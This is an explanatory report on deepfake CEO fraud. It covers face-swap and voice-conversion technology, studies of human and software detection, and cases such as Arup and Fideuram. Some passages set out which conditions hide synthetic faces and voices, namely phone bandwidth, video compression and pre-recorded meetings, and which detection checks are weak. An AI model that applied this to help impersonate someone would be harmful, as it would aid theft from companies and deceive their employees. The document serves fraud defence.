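Face swapping replaces the face in a video with another person's face. On a live call, the software gives the caller the executive's features in each frame while keeping the caller's own expression, gaze and head position. It works much like voice conversion, and a face recognition network often provides the description of the person to copy. The caller's shoulders, room and usually hair remain visible, so an impostor still looks wrong if their hair or build doesn't match the executive's.

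Face reenactment uses the caller's movements to animate a still picture of the executive. Ting-Chun Wang, Arun Mallya and Ming-Yu Liu (2021) of the chipmaker Nvidia developed a version for video meetings in *One-Shot Free-View Neural Talking-Head Synthesis for Video Conferencing*. Their software sends one photograph, then only information about how the head turns and how points on the face move. The receiving computer warps the photograph to match. This used about a tenth of the data of a conventional video of similar quality.

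With reenactment, the hair, clothes and background come from the photograph and can all be genuine. But the software has to generate whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth behind closed lips or the far side of the head.

Live video is harder to fake than live audio, partly because it contains much more data. A second of speech in the systems of Ma and Zheng consists of 16,000 measurements, while a second of ordinary high-definition video, at 30 pictures a second, has more than 27 million pixels. A face also changes in ways that a voice does not. When the head turns, the software must show a side view that it may never have seen. When a hand crosses the mouth, it must work out which pixels belong to the hand and leave them unchanged. The light on the face changes whenever the caller moves or their screen turns from dark to white.

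Copying the lighting from a performer's face onto a new face can also carry over part of the performer's face shape, because shadows depend on that shape. When a method in *MYSTIQUE* (2026) copied the lighting in a single pass, the new face picked up features such as a wide jaw. A second pass, which first bent the lighting information to fit the new face, reduced the problem.

### Speed or stability

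Many fast face swaps process each video frame separately, which can make the face flicker. *VFace* (2026) also lists inconsistent expressions and a face that gradually looks less like the right person as problems in swapped video. Newer methods process groups of frames together, which makes the result steadier but slower.

In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds on the same consumer graphics card. An established picture-by-picture method produced 28.6 pictures a second with a delay of 0.05 seconds. Their own system, which works on groups of pictures, produced 21 a second and remained stable in videos of up to ten minutes, long enough for many business calls. It followed head position and lighting a little more closely but took 1.78 seconds to process each group. The delay would be longer on a live call because the system would first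 have to wait for the camera to record each group.

That may be acceptable for a live broadcast, whose viewers don't expect an answer, but it would make a phone conversation very awkward. Smaller groups cut the processing time to 0.35 seconds, but the video ran at a jerky 11 pictures a second. In these tests, a fraudster could not have had a swap that was both steady and fast enough for normal conversation.

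However, the older method scored higher for similarity to the copied face, at 0.735 against 0.577 for the new system. These scores come from face recognition software, and Luo and colleagues argue that their examples look more realistic despite the lower score. Partly covered faces stay stable in their examples, but they didn't score these separately. They also trained and tested the system on film-like footage, so a poorly lit home office with a cheap webcam could be harder.

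A video call also needs the voice and the lips to match. Viewers notice a mismatch when the sound is about 45 ms early or 125 ms late, according to the International Telecommunication Union's *Relative timing of sound and vision for broadcasting* (1998). Pairing the 0.05-second face swap with Zheng and colleagues' voice conversion would make the sound about 250 ms late. Delaying the picture would fix that, but the picture would then lag as much as the voice. A phone call avoids the problem, which may be one reason the callers allegedly imitated chief executives' voices and only sometimes their faces.

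### What a phone line or a video call hides

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and many newer calls stop at around 7,000. Speech contains higher frequencies, which make sounds like "s" and "f" crisp. Sound stored as 16,000 measurements a second can't include frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so converted speech stored this way would sound dull beside a studio recording, but a phone call would remove those frequencies from the real chief executive's voice too.

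Ma and colleagues found that artificial speech tended to be too smooth, with false traces in the high frequencies, and they added a training stage to reduce both problems. An old phone line would remove any of these traces that remained above 3,400 hertz. Phone systems also compress speech by discarding fine detail, and they estimate the missing sound when data is lost. This gives genuine voices a slightly metallic or slurred quality that people have learned to ignore.

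The conversion software works on the caller's speech before it enters the phone network, so it can use a clean signal from a good microphone, while the employee hears only the result degraded by the line. The conversion works much better with clean input. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, the speech recogniser got 3.3 per cent of characters wrong in converted speech when the original recordings were clean and 12.8 per cent when they were noisy. The error rate for the unconverted recordings rose only from 0.4 to 2.9 per cent, so much of the increase came from the conversion.

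Video compression can also hide flaws in a fake face. To save data, meeting software smooths skin texture and blurs fine edges, including the jawline, where a swapped face has to blend into a real neck. The picture is often small too. A face that fills a third of the height of a 720-line video is only 240 pixels tall, and it may be smaller when the screen shows several participants. Viewers can therefore mistake flaws they would notice in a cinema for the effects of a bad connection.

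Even on a poor connection, compression can't disguise larger mistakes, such as a wrong word, a two-second wait before every answer or a mouth that appears on top of a passing hand. An employee who knew the chief executive well enough would also notice an unfamiliar way of speaking.

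## Can people or software tell that a caller is fake?

People and software can sometimes tell that a caller is fake, but not reliably enough for a company to risk millions of dollars on their judgment. Listeners in experiments usually accept a cloned voice as the real person's. Detection software often does better than people on stored recordings, but it has done poorly on recordings of live video calls. Most of the experiments also differ from an employee's situation in ways that could make spotting a fake caller at work easier or harder.

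### Recognising a voice

An employee who answers a call must first judge whether the voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real one. They used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people in the United States, from two recorded prompts each. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell the listeners that some voices were artificial.

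The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one person, and 83 per cent of the time when one clip was a clone. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11 per cent, so listeners weren't just saying "same" to everything.

Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), where 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 American public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker in 59 per cent of responses, but they accepted a genuine recording from another occasion in only 69 per cent.

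Recording conditions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips for one project, while the public figures' clips came from various interviews and podcasts. When Tang and Groh played two segments of the same recording, listeners answered "same" 91 per cent of the time. Employees are used to the chief executive sounding different in a car than in a meeting, which presumably helps an impostor.

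Most of these voices were unfamiliar. Even with public figures, Tang and Groh's listeners failed to name the speaker in 78 per cent of responses. Earlier research that Tang and Groh review suggests people make fewer mistakes with voices they know, so a close colleague of the chief executive might do better. But the listeners heard a genuine sample seconds before the clone, while an employee has to judge the caller from memory.

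In the study *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned the voices of participants' relatives or friends and placed scam calls that seemed to come from the real person's number. The recipients found the calls highly persuasive, which suggests that knowing a voice is weak protection against a clone. The study had 14 participants in seven pairs, too few to establish a success rate, and people may react faster to a relative in trouble than to a boss calling about a takeover.

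People can also misjudge videos of familiar faces. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants watched videos and judged whether each showed the named person. They accepted about 27 per cent of the manipulated clips and rejected about 12 per cent of the genuine ones.

### Telling real speech from artificial speech

An employee could also judge whether the voice sounds artificial, regardless of whose it is. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), the standard summary of older research, combined 56 papers. Those papers covered 86,155 participants, who were right 55.5 per cent of the time across all media and 62 per cent of the time for audio, according to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Results vary a lot with the voices and the task, and a review in *Does Cognitive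 Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent in many voice studies.

Detection rates for good clones are at or below the bottom of that range. Barrington and her colleagues asked another 300 people to label single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones.

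*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. The researchers made 40 clones with ElevenLabs, each from about four minutes of speech, and mixed them with recordings of the 40 real speakers. Fifty listeners labelled 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices as human. In a second test, with 50 new listeners, the researchers added some obviously weaker artificial voices. Both the clones and the real voices sounded more human by comparison, and the figures rose to 70 and 72 per cent.

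Lavan and her colleagues made the task harder by removing breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip. An employee would hear such sounds on a call, but they may not help much, because a caller who uses voice conversion breathes and hesitates naturally, and the software may keep some of that in the fake voice.

Müller and Choong ran the largest listening test, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about speech from 138 artificial voice systems and from real speakers. Players spotted 71 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar game in 2021. But they recognised only 64 per cent of the real speech, down from 73 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of all recorded speech. The two games used different recordings, which may explain part of the drop.

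If people doubt a third of genuine speech, an employee's feeling that a caller sounds artificial is poor evidence of fraud. A company that told staff to hang up whenever they had that feeling would cut off many real executives.

Practice helps a little. In the game, which revealed the right answer after each clip, accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after more than 15. Some of that gain may be due to weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not improve their judgements.

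### When nobody has warned the listener

Participants who have to label clips as real or fake know to expect fakes, whereas an accounts employee usually doesn't. Andrew Lewis and colleagues measured the difference this makes, using video, in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023). According to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, they divided 1,093 UK residents into three groups. One group watched five genuine videos, and another watched a set that included a deepfake, without a warning. About a third of each of these two groups reported something unusual, with no measurable difference between them. In the third group, which was warned, only 22 per cent correctly picked out the deepfake as the sole fake.

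An artificial caller may be easier to spot in live conversation, because it has to react. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) describes video calls between AI avatars and 200 people who did not know in advance that they would be talking to one. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1 per cent said they never had. The most common clues were unnatural movement and the tone of the voice.

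This result is more reassuring than it should be. The researchers asked people how long they took to realise they were talking to an AI. That question gave away the answer and may have led some to exaggerate how quickly they knew. Chatbots chose the avatars' words, and the avatars took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, whereas a human impostor with fast voice conversion can reply in about half a second. The avatars were also strangers, so nobody had a reason to trust them as an employee might trust the boss.

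None of these experiments put listeners under pressure to move real money. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) came a little closer by using the openings of scam calls, and its 22 participants did worse than chance. But they heard clips of only 10 to 15 seconds and had nothing to lose. An employee on a real call has longer to listen but must also follow the caller's story and think about the payment, which leaves less attention for the voice.

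Barrington, Cooper and Farid suggest using the extra time to ask open-ended questions. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 per cent for clips of people reading aloud and 77 per cent for unscripted speech. But all the fakes in that test came from text-to-speech software, so the advice may work less well against voice conversion.

### How a detector learns, and why it fails on new material

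A typical detector is a neural network that learns from thousands of recordings labelled as real or fake. It gives each recording a score, and training adjusts the network until the fakes score higher. Developers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags any recording that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real callers.

Researchers use two common measures to compare detectors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

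Software can be much better than people at telling real recorded clips from fake ones. Müller and Choong's detector judged 94.5 per cent of the clips in their game correctly, while the players judged 69 per cent correctly. The detector did worse on fakes from the family of systems that includes VALL-E, judging 84 per cent correctly.

A detector can learn any difference between the real and fake recordings it is trained on, including accidental ones. An earlier team led by Müller reported in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that real recordings in a widely used collection tended to begin with a longer silence than fakes. A model given only the length of that silence reached 85 per cent accuracy without analysing any speech, but it would be useless on a phone call.

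Even a detector that has learned real traces of artificial speech may recognise only those left by particular programs. Newer programs leave different traces, and compression can erase them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) measured the effect on fakes that people had circulated, in material that included 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50 per cent lower for video and 48 per cent lower for audio than on earlier benchmarks. A detector that started with an AUC near 1, a perfect score, would do little better than guessing after such a fall.

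Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy on that material, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The same survey cites a benchmark in which simple changes to quality defeated most open-source detectors. In a University of Florida study (2026), programs were up to 97 per cent accurate on still pictures of faces but did no better than chance on videos, which people judged correctly about two thirds of the time.

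Software can detect fake speech over a phone line. The organisers of a contest called ASVspoof 2021 sent real and artificial speech through telephone and internet-call systems, and the best entry had an equal error rate of 1.3 per cent. In a separate task with compressed audio, partly from unfamiliar sources, the best rate was 15.6 per cent. Unfamiliar material seems to have reduced accuracy more than the phone line did. But Müller's team found the uneven silences in this contest's data too, so the telephone result may overstate how well the software detects fakes.

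Barrington, Bohacek and Farid more recently tested existing detectors, without retraining them, on recordings of the live avatar calls. The lowest equal error rate was 23 per cent for audio and 33 per cent for video. One text detector had a rate of 8 per cent, but it worked by recognising a chatbot's wording, which would be absent if a human impostor did the talking.

These detectors also had the whole recording. On a real call, the software has to detect a fake while people are still speaking. *SENTRY* (2026) points out that the money may be gone by the time anyone can analyse a recording, and proposes putting detection in the network that carries the call.

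### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm when few calls are fake. Suppose a company receives 100,000 calls, of which 10 are fake, and its detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of real calls. It will catch 9 or 10 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,000 real calls. Only about one alarm in 200 will be right, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

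The detector performs as promised, but real calls are so much more common than fakes that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alarms than true ones. The company can make a larger share of the alarms correct by screening only calls that request a large payment. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 calls do, including all 10 fakes. The same detector would then wrongly flag about 4 of the 190 real calls, and 71 per cent of its alarms would be right.

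The table also includes a weaker detector with an equal error rate of 23 per cent, the same as the best audio detector's rate on the avatar calls. The numbers of calls are all invented.

| Calls screened | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Fakes caught (of 10) | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 200 payment requests | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 4 | 71% |
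| All 100,000 | 77% | 23% | 7.7 | 22,998 | 0.03% |
| 200 payment requests | 77% | 23% | 7.7 | 44 | 15% |

Narrow screening works only if it covers the calls that use fake voices. In the alleged New York scheme, the supposed lawyer provided the account details, and he may have used his own voice. A filter for payment requests might therefore check his call and skip the one with the cloned voice. The company would also have to screen calls about confidential deals, so it would check more real calls and get more false alarms.

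### Turn your head, or answer a question

Common advice for video calls is to ask the other person to turn their head or pass a hand in front of their face, because face-swapping software struggles with both. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests in 108 live sessions, 72 of them with a swapped face. Six volunteers followed randomly chosen instructions while a detector scored the video.

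The detector had an AUC of 0.88 when the volunteers held still and 0.99 when its scores were averaged over several gestures, so a series of movements clearly helped. Single gestures were less dependable. Head movements seemed to help against both face-swapping programs, but with six people the gain could be due to chance. Covering part of the face made one program's fakes harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 0.91 to 0.84, probably because that program was running an option that keeps objects in front of the face intact.

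The complete system missed 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. An executive who was wrongly rejected one time in nine would probably ask the company to drop the test. Firc and colleagues tested software, so their results don't show that an employee watching a small, compressed picture would notice the same flaws. Asking a caller to turn their head also doesn't help on an ordinary phone call, which has no video.

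A personal question can expose a fake caller on the phone too, however good the imitation is. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received calls from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) cites the case as an example of protection that didn't depend on the sound or picture.

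Some indirect evidence suggests that such questions are effective. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-chat game in which players had to tell a friend from an impersonator. The researchers banned questions like what someone gave a friend for a birthday, because these would "trivialize the game".

The same study shows how the defence could weaken. The researchers gave an AI system ten years of one author's messages and had it imitate him in chats with people who knew him. Those people picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too close to chance to show that they could tell the difference. The researchers still banned personal questions, so the system never had to answer any. But a fraudster with access to an executive's mailbox could look up many of the answers, with or without AI.

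The question also works only if the two people share a memory. A mid-level accountant may share none with the chief executive, and may not dare to question the boss. Participants in *You Creep!* saw a codeword agreed in advance as the only ready defence. A codeword can work without a shared memory, provided nobody sends it by email.

### What an alarm is good for

Detectors look for artificial sound or video, but an employee needs to know who is calling and whether the request is genuine. An impostor who plays a lawyer in his own voice produces no artificial sound to detect. And in 2025 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, had an AI avatar deliver his opening remarks on an earnings call, so a detector that correctly identified the avatar as artificial would have flagged a legitimate speaker.

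Ho and colleagues add that even a perfect detector does not prevent a theft if the warning comes after the payment or the employee ignores it. They propose judging a defence by the share of attacks it stops in time and the share of genuine calls it leaves undisturbed.

Detection software is still useful alongside other checks, because it can run on every high-risk call, including those where the employee suspects nothing. If staff respond to an alarm simply by confirming the request through another channel, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. The greater danger is that staff will assume a call is genuine because the software raised no alarm. In the invented example, the weaker detector would raise no alarm on about 149 of the 200 payment requests, and two or three of those would be fake.

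## How much does AI add to a fraud that already existed?

Thefts on this scale were possible without AI. Fraudsters who posed as company bosses or ministers stole tens of millions of euros at a time before anyone could clone a voice well enough for a phone call, and they already told stories about secret deals. AI mainly seems to help them deceive people who know the person they are imitating. The best evidence for this comes from cases at the engineering firm Arup in 2024 and the Italian bank Fideuram in 2026.

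### Fake presidents on the telephone

The French call CEO fraud *l'arnaque au président*, the president scam, because many French companies call their head the *président*. Gilbert Chikli is the man most closely associated with it. In 2005 and 2006 he and a few accomplices targeted about thirty French companies, including Galeries Lafayette and Disneyland Paris, and allegedly took more than €7 million, according to Grands Avocats' *Gilbert Chikli, père fondateur de « l'arnaque au président »*. The Peninsula's *Con man sentenced in absentia in France for million-euro hoax* (2015) reports that he posed as the victim's boss or as a secret service agent.

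The two roles could support each other. In the best-known case, the supposed head of France's postal bank phoned a branch manager in 2005 and told her to help a secret agent trace terrorist money. She packed €358,000 in cash into a bag and handed it over in the toilets of a Paris café. Much like the false lawyer in the alleged New York scheme, the agent seemed to confirm the boss's story and gave her an official reason to tell nobody.

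A Paris court sentenced Chikli in his absence to seven years in prison in May 2015, six years after he fled to Israel. JTA's *Film on Famed French Fraudster Living Free In Israel Stirs Unease* says he took more than $8 million and needed only "an authoritative voice and phone credit". He had to sound like a boss, but not necessarily like a particular one, because many employees of a large company have never spoken to its president.

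### A minister in a silicone mask

Chikli's next fraud did require a visual likeness. He and an accomplice, Anthony Lasarevitsch, ran a scheme in which an impostor posing as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, asked rich people for money. According to Hugh Schofield's 2019 report for the BBC, the impostor said he needed ransoms for French hostages, and that the payments had to stay secret because France officially does not pay ransoms. On some video calls he wore a silicone mask of Le Drian's face and sat in a copy of the minister's office.

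Three victims paid about €55 million in total, including €20 million from the Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of Ismaili Muslims, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Fraudsters who posed as French minister to steal €55 mil* (2020). The gang approached almost 150 people, according to the American true-crime channel Oxygen, so about one in fifty paid.

In March 2020 a Paris court gave Chikli 11 years in prison and a €2 million fine, and Lasarevitsch seven years, as DW's *France* (2020) reported. Six months later an appeal court cut Chikli's sentence to 10 years and left Lasarevitsch's unchanged, according to the news agency AFP.

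### Fifty million euros by email

FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, lost about €50 million to emails alone. In January 2016 someone posing as the chief executive, Walter Stephan, emailed the finance department and asked for transfers for a supposed acquisition. The company later put the total at €52.8 million, of which banks had frozen €10.9 million. The supervisory board dismissed Stephan that May for serious breaches of duty connected to the fraud. Nobody appears to have stood trial for writing the emails.

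The Belgian bank Crelan disclosed in the same month as FACC that a similar fraud had cost it more than €70 million. Prices in the euro area have since risen by roughly 30 per cent, so FACC's loss would be about €65 million in 2026 money.

### The doubtful first voice clone

The first widely reported theft with a cloned voice took place in March 2019. According to Catherine Stupp's report in the Wall Street Journal that August, the head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the British executive paid. The caller rang again to say that the parent company had refunded the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. By then the executive had noticed that the refund had not arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, and he did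 not pay again.

The claim that the caller used AI came from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Its fraud specialist, Rüdiger Kirsch, said the victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Nobody had recorded the call. Kirsch tried a commercial voice-cloning product on his own voice and found the result convincing, but this shows only that such software existed.

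A German-speaking impostor with a similar voice could have made the same impression over the phone. The caller also held a conversation, which was harder to do with a cloned voice in 2019 than five years later. The victim had a reason to remember the imitation as perfect, because a perfect imitation would make the mistake easier to forgive. AI may have been involved, but the evidence for it in this case is weak.

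### Arup and the meeting full of fakes

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in Hong Kong in early 2024. A finance employee suspected fraud when he received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. He then joined a video meeting where the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present, but he was the only real participant. The meeting reassured him, and he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he later contacted head office.

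Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells the case and also says that the first message made the employee suspicious, though the article wrongly describes the victim as a financial institution. His suspicion matters because it allows something close to a comparison within one case, since the message alone did not persuade him but the message followed by the video did.

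Hong Kong police concluded that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public footage of the executives. The employee only had to introduce himself, and the fake executives gave their orders without a real discussion. The fraudsters therefore avoided most of the difficulties of swapping a face live, as well as questions they might not have been able to answer.

### Fideuram: a text message, a familiar voice and €95 million

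Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender, manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The sender urgently requested several transfers so that the group would not miss a financial deal abroad. He said the money had to go through Fideuram's treasury for technical reasons, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which follows an investigation by Corriere della Sera.

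That excuse dealt with an obvious objection that the impostors who approached Gen could not answer. The amount was also plausible. Il Post reports that the sender asked for close to €100 million, which is normal for deals of this kind.

Molesini then got a phone call from a man who sounded like the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and recognised the voice. The real lawyer knew nothing about the call. Two people told Reuters that the callers had used AI to replicate his voice (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026).

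Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then gave details of the companies and foreign accounts that were to receive the money. Molesini told the bank's chief financial officer to make the transfers, and about €95 million went out, mostly to China and Hong Kong. No report suggests that the financial officer dealt with the impostors. His instruction really did come from his chairman, so even a perfect detector of fake voices on his phone would have found nothing wrong.

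Fideuram's internal controls flagged the transfers after they were made, and the bank contacted other banks. One in China blocked more than €40 million and returned it. Prosecutors in Milan, working with colleagues in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal, and an Italian judge ordered the money seized in May, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026).

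Reuters reports that the authorities recovered about €53 million of the €95 million and that about €36 million is still missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. The second il Giornale article puts the recovered sum at €59 million, which would account for the difference. The most likely explanation is that Reuters counted the Chinese money as exactly €40 million, when the real figure was about €46 million. On either account, a little under two fifths of the money is missing, and the fraudsters have reportedly converted it into cryptocurrency.

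Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation. Prosecutors are investigating one foreign national on suspicion of computer fraud. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters, and nobody has published a recording of the call or an analysis of it. It is fairly clear that someone imitated the lawyer's voice well enough to deceive an acquaintance, but the claim that they used AI rests on unnamed sources. AI is a more likely explanation than it was in 2019, because good cloning software had become easy to obtain.

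The fraud resembles the alleged New York scheme and took place in the last month that indictment covers. No public report connects the two. The age il Giornale gives for the Italian suspect does not match that of any of the three New York defendants.

Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds on banks that reportedly involved cloned voices. In one, a manager allegedly authorised about €24 million in May 2026. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million. Investigators have recovered part of the money in both cases and have so far found no link between them and Fideuram.

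### How some targets noticed

Before an impostor called him in July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages in the name of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that the sender described a large confidential acquisition and told him to expect an NDA. On the phone, the impostor said he was using an unfamiliar number because the matter was too sensitive for his usual one. He had a convincing southern Italian accent, like Vigna's. The executive noticed slightly mechanical intonation, but he relied on a question about a book to check the caller's identity. The call ended after he asked it.

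Very similar knowledge had exposed the false Le Drian years earlier. Oxygen reports that Macky Sall, then president of Senegal, noticed that the supposed minister addressed him with the formal *vous*, although he and the real Le Drian were friends and used *tu*. The champagne producer Bruno Paillard wondered why the French government would come to him.

Sall and the Ferrari executive each knew something about their relationship with the person being impersonated that the impostor did not, and a better voice or mask would not have supplied it. Doubting the story was enough for Paillard, who needed no private knowledge.

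### The cases compared

| Case | Sum taken | Person imitated | Channel | Evidence that AI was used | How the fraud came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French companies, 2005–06 | More than €7 million | Company heads, secret agents | Phone | None | Not reported in detail |
| False Le Drian, about 2015–17 | About €55 million | Defence minister | Phone, video with a mask | None | People who refused to pay told the police |
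| FACC, 2016 | About €50 million | Chief executive | Email | None | Not reported in detail |
| British energy company, 2019 | €220,000 | Head of the parent company | Phone | Insurer's opinion, no recording | Refund never came, and a call came from an Austrian number |
| Arup, 2024 | About US$25.6 million | Financial chief and colleagues | Message, video meeting | Police findings | Employee contacted head office |
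| Ferrari, 2024 | Nothing | Chief executive | WhatsApp, phone | Target's impression of the voice | Question about a book |
| Fideuram, 2026 | About €95 million, of which about €36 million is missing | Parent company's chief executive (in writing), lawyer (by voice) | WhatsApp, phone, email | Unnamed sources, no published analysis | Bank's internal controls |

### The argument that AI changes little

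Anyone who thinks AI adds little can point to the sums in the table. FACC lost about twice as much to emails as Arup did to a video meeting. Fideuram sent more than either company, but the €36 million still missing after the recoveries is less than FACC's final loss.

The fraudsters' stories barely changed either. Il Giornale mentions an earlier loss of €18 million at the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont, in a fraud that India's Economic Times described in January 2019. Someone posing as the group's chief executive emailed the head of its Indian subsidiary, then held conference calls about a secret acquisition in China. Impostors on the calls played the chief executive and a Swiss lawyer. They said the Indian company would have to pay because regulatory problems prevented the money from coming from Italy.

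Seven years later, the people who defrauded Fideuram told almost the same story, including the false lawyer and the reason a subsidiary had to pay. The report on the Indian case did not mention AI. The impostors seem to have succeeded with their own voices, perhaps because the subsidiary's head did not know the voices of the people they impersonated well.

A later fraud resembled the Le Drian one but used AI. In 2025 someone used a cloned voice to pose as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked the businessman Massimo Moratti for money to free two hostages who did not exist. Moratti sent nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered. The Le Drian gang, which used a mask, had taken about 55 times as much with the same story, though it had longer to work before the public heard about it.

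In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa similarly argues that the voice in the New York case was convincing mostly because of the material around it, such as the NDA and the lawyers' real names. If he is right, companies that worry mainly about deepfakes are paying too little attention to what makes the fraud convincing.

Comparing the largest thefts is a poor way to measure what AI adds, because how much a company can lose depends on how much money it has and how large a payment one person can approve. Suppose cloned voices doubled the number of successful frauds without changing the amount each victim could send. Total losses would double, but the largest single theft might be no bigger than before. The older cases show that AI isn't necessary for a very large theft, but AI could still make such thefts much more common.

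### Deceiving people who know the voice

Before voice cloning, an impostor on the phone had to avoid anyone who knew the real executive well, as the fraudsters in the SEC's 2018 report mostly did. This limited whom impostors could approach, and often how much money those people could move.

The Fideuram fraudsters were not bound by that limit. They deceived the chairman of a bank by imitating a lawyer he knew, and a chairman can initiate payments that an ordinary accounts employee cannot. If the reports are accurate, this is the clearest sign of a real change. Molesini took the familiar voice as evidence that the WhatsApp message was genuine.

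The fraud might still have worked without AI. No one has reported that the fraudsters imitated Messina's voice, and Molesini apparently accepted a text message as coming from him. They might have succeeded by posing as an unknown lawyer from the same firm. The Arup case is better evidence that AI made a difference, because the employee had doubts before he saw the familiar faces and paid afterwards. Even there, nobody knows whether an ordinary phone call would have reassured him.

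Deepfake videos can also deceive people who know the person shown. In *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*, the journalist Palmer (2026) writes that a friend of several decades posted a real video of himself beside a deepfake. Palmer could not tell which was which, although he has covered the technology for years and knew that one was fake. The Arup employee did not have that advantage. One anecdote proves little, but it agrees with the experiments in which listeners accepted most cloned voices.

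### Less skill, more languages, more attempts?

Other claims about AI have less support in these cases. One is that it reduces the acting skill a fraudster needs. It does reduce the need for mimicry. Very few people can imitate a particular stranger, and a gang would struggle to find someone who could imitate twenty chief executives. With voice conversion, one caller can use a different voice for every company.

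The caller still has to behave like a chief executive. Imitating the boss's voice does not stop a caller from hesitating over a simple question. Chikli was good at sounding important and thinking quickly, and the software does not provide those skills. The makers of the Arup video avoided the problem by leaving almost no room for conversation, which worked once but would be hard to repeat with an employee who asks questions.

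AI also helps fraudsters write in other languages. A chatbot can turn a clumsy email into fluent Italian or Japanese, without the spelling mistakes that used to give many frauds away. AI helps less with live speech, because most fast voice conversion systems keep the caller's accent and translating a conversation takes extra time. A gang that wants to phone a Japanese company probably still needs someone who speaks Japanese well.

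The claim about numbers is the hardest to judge. AI can find employees' names and write a different email to each, and text-to-speech cloning could leave thousands of voicemails. But a live call with voice conversion needs a human caller throughout. Fully automatic callers would remove that limit. None of the cases here appears to have involved one, so they cannot show how well such callers would work.

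### What the New York indictment supports

The indictment offers some evidence that AI helps with this kind of fraud. The group allegedly kept using it to imitate chief executives for more than a year and a half, and would presumably have stopped if its members had thought the imitation was useless. This is only weak evidence of how much AI helped, because cloning a voice costs little and even a small advantage could justify it.

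The software may also have been useful because the six companies with itemised losses presumably have six different chief executives, and one person could not have convincingly imitated them all unaided. That would matter only if the employees knew what their chief executives sounded like, which no public account of the case has established.

ABC News reported thousands of alleged targets, a number that a few people with a contact list and a template could have emailed by hand. Over 19 months, or roughly 410 working days, two thousand companies would mean about five new approaches a day, and five thousand would mean about twelve. The published allegations mention the use of AI to imitate people, but not to choose targets or write to them.

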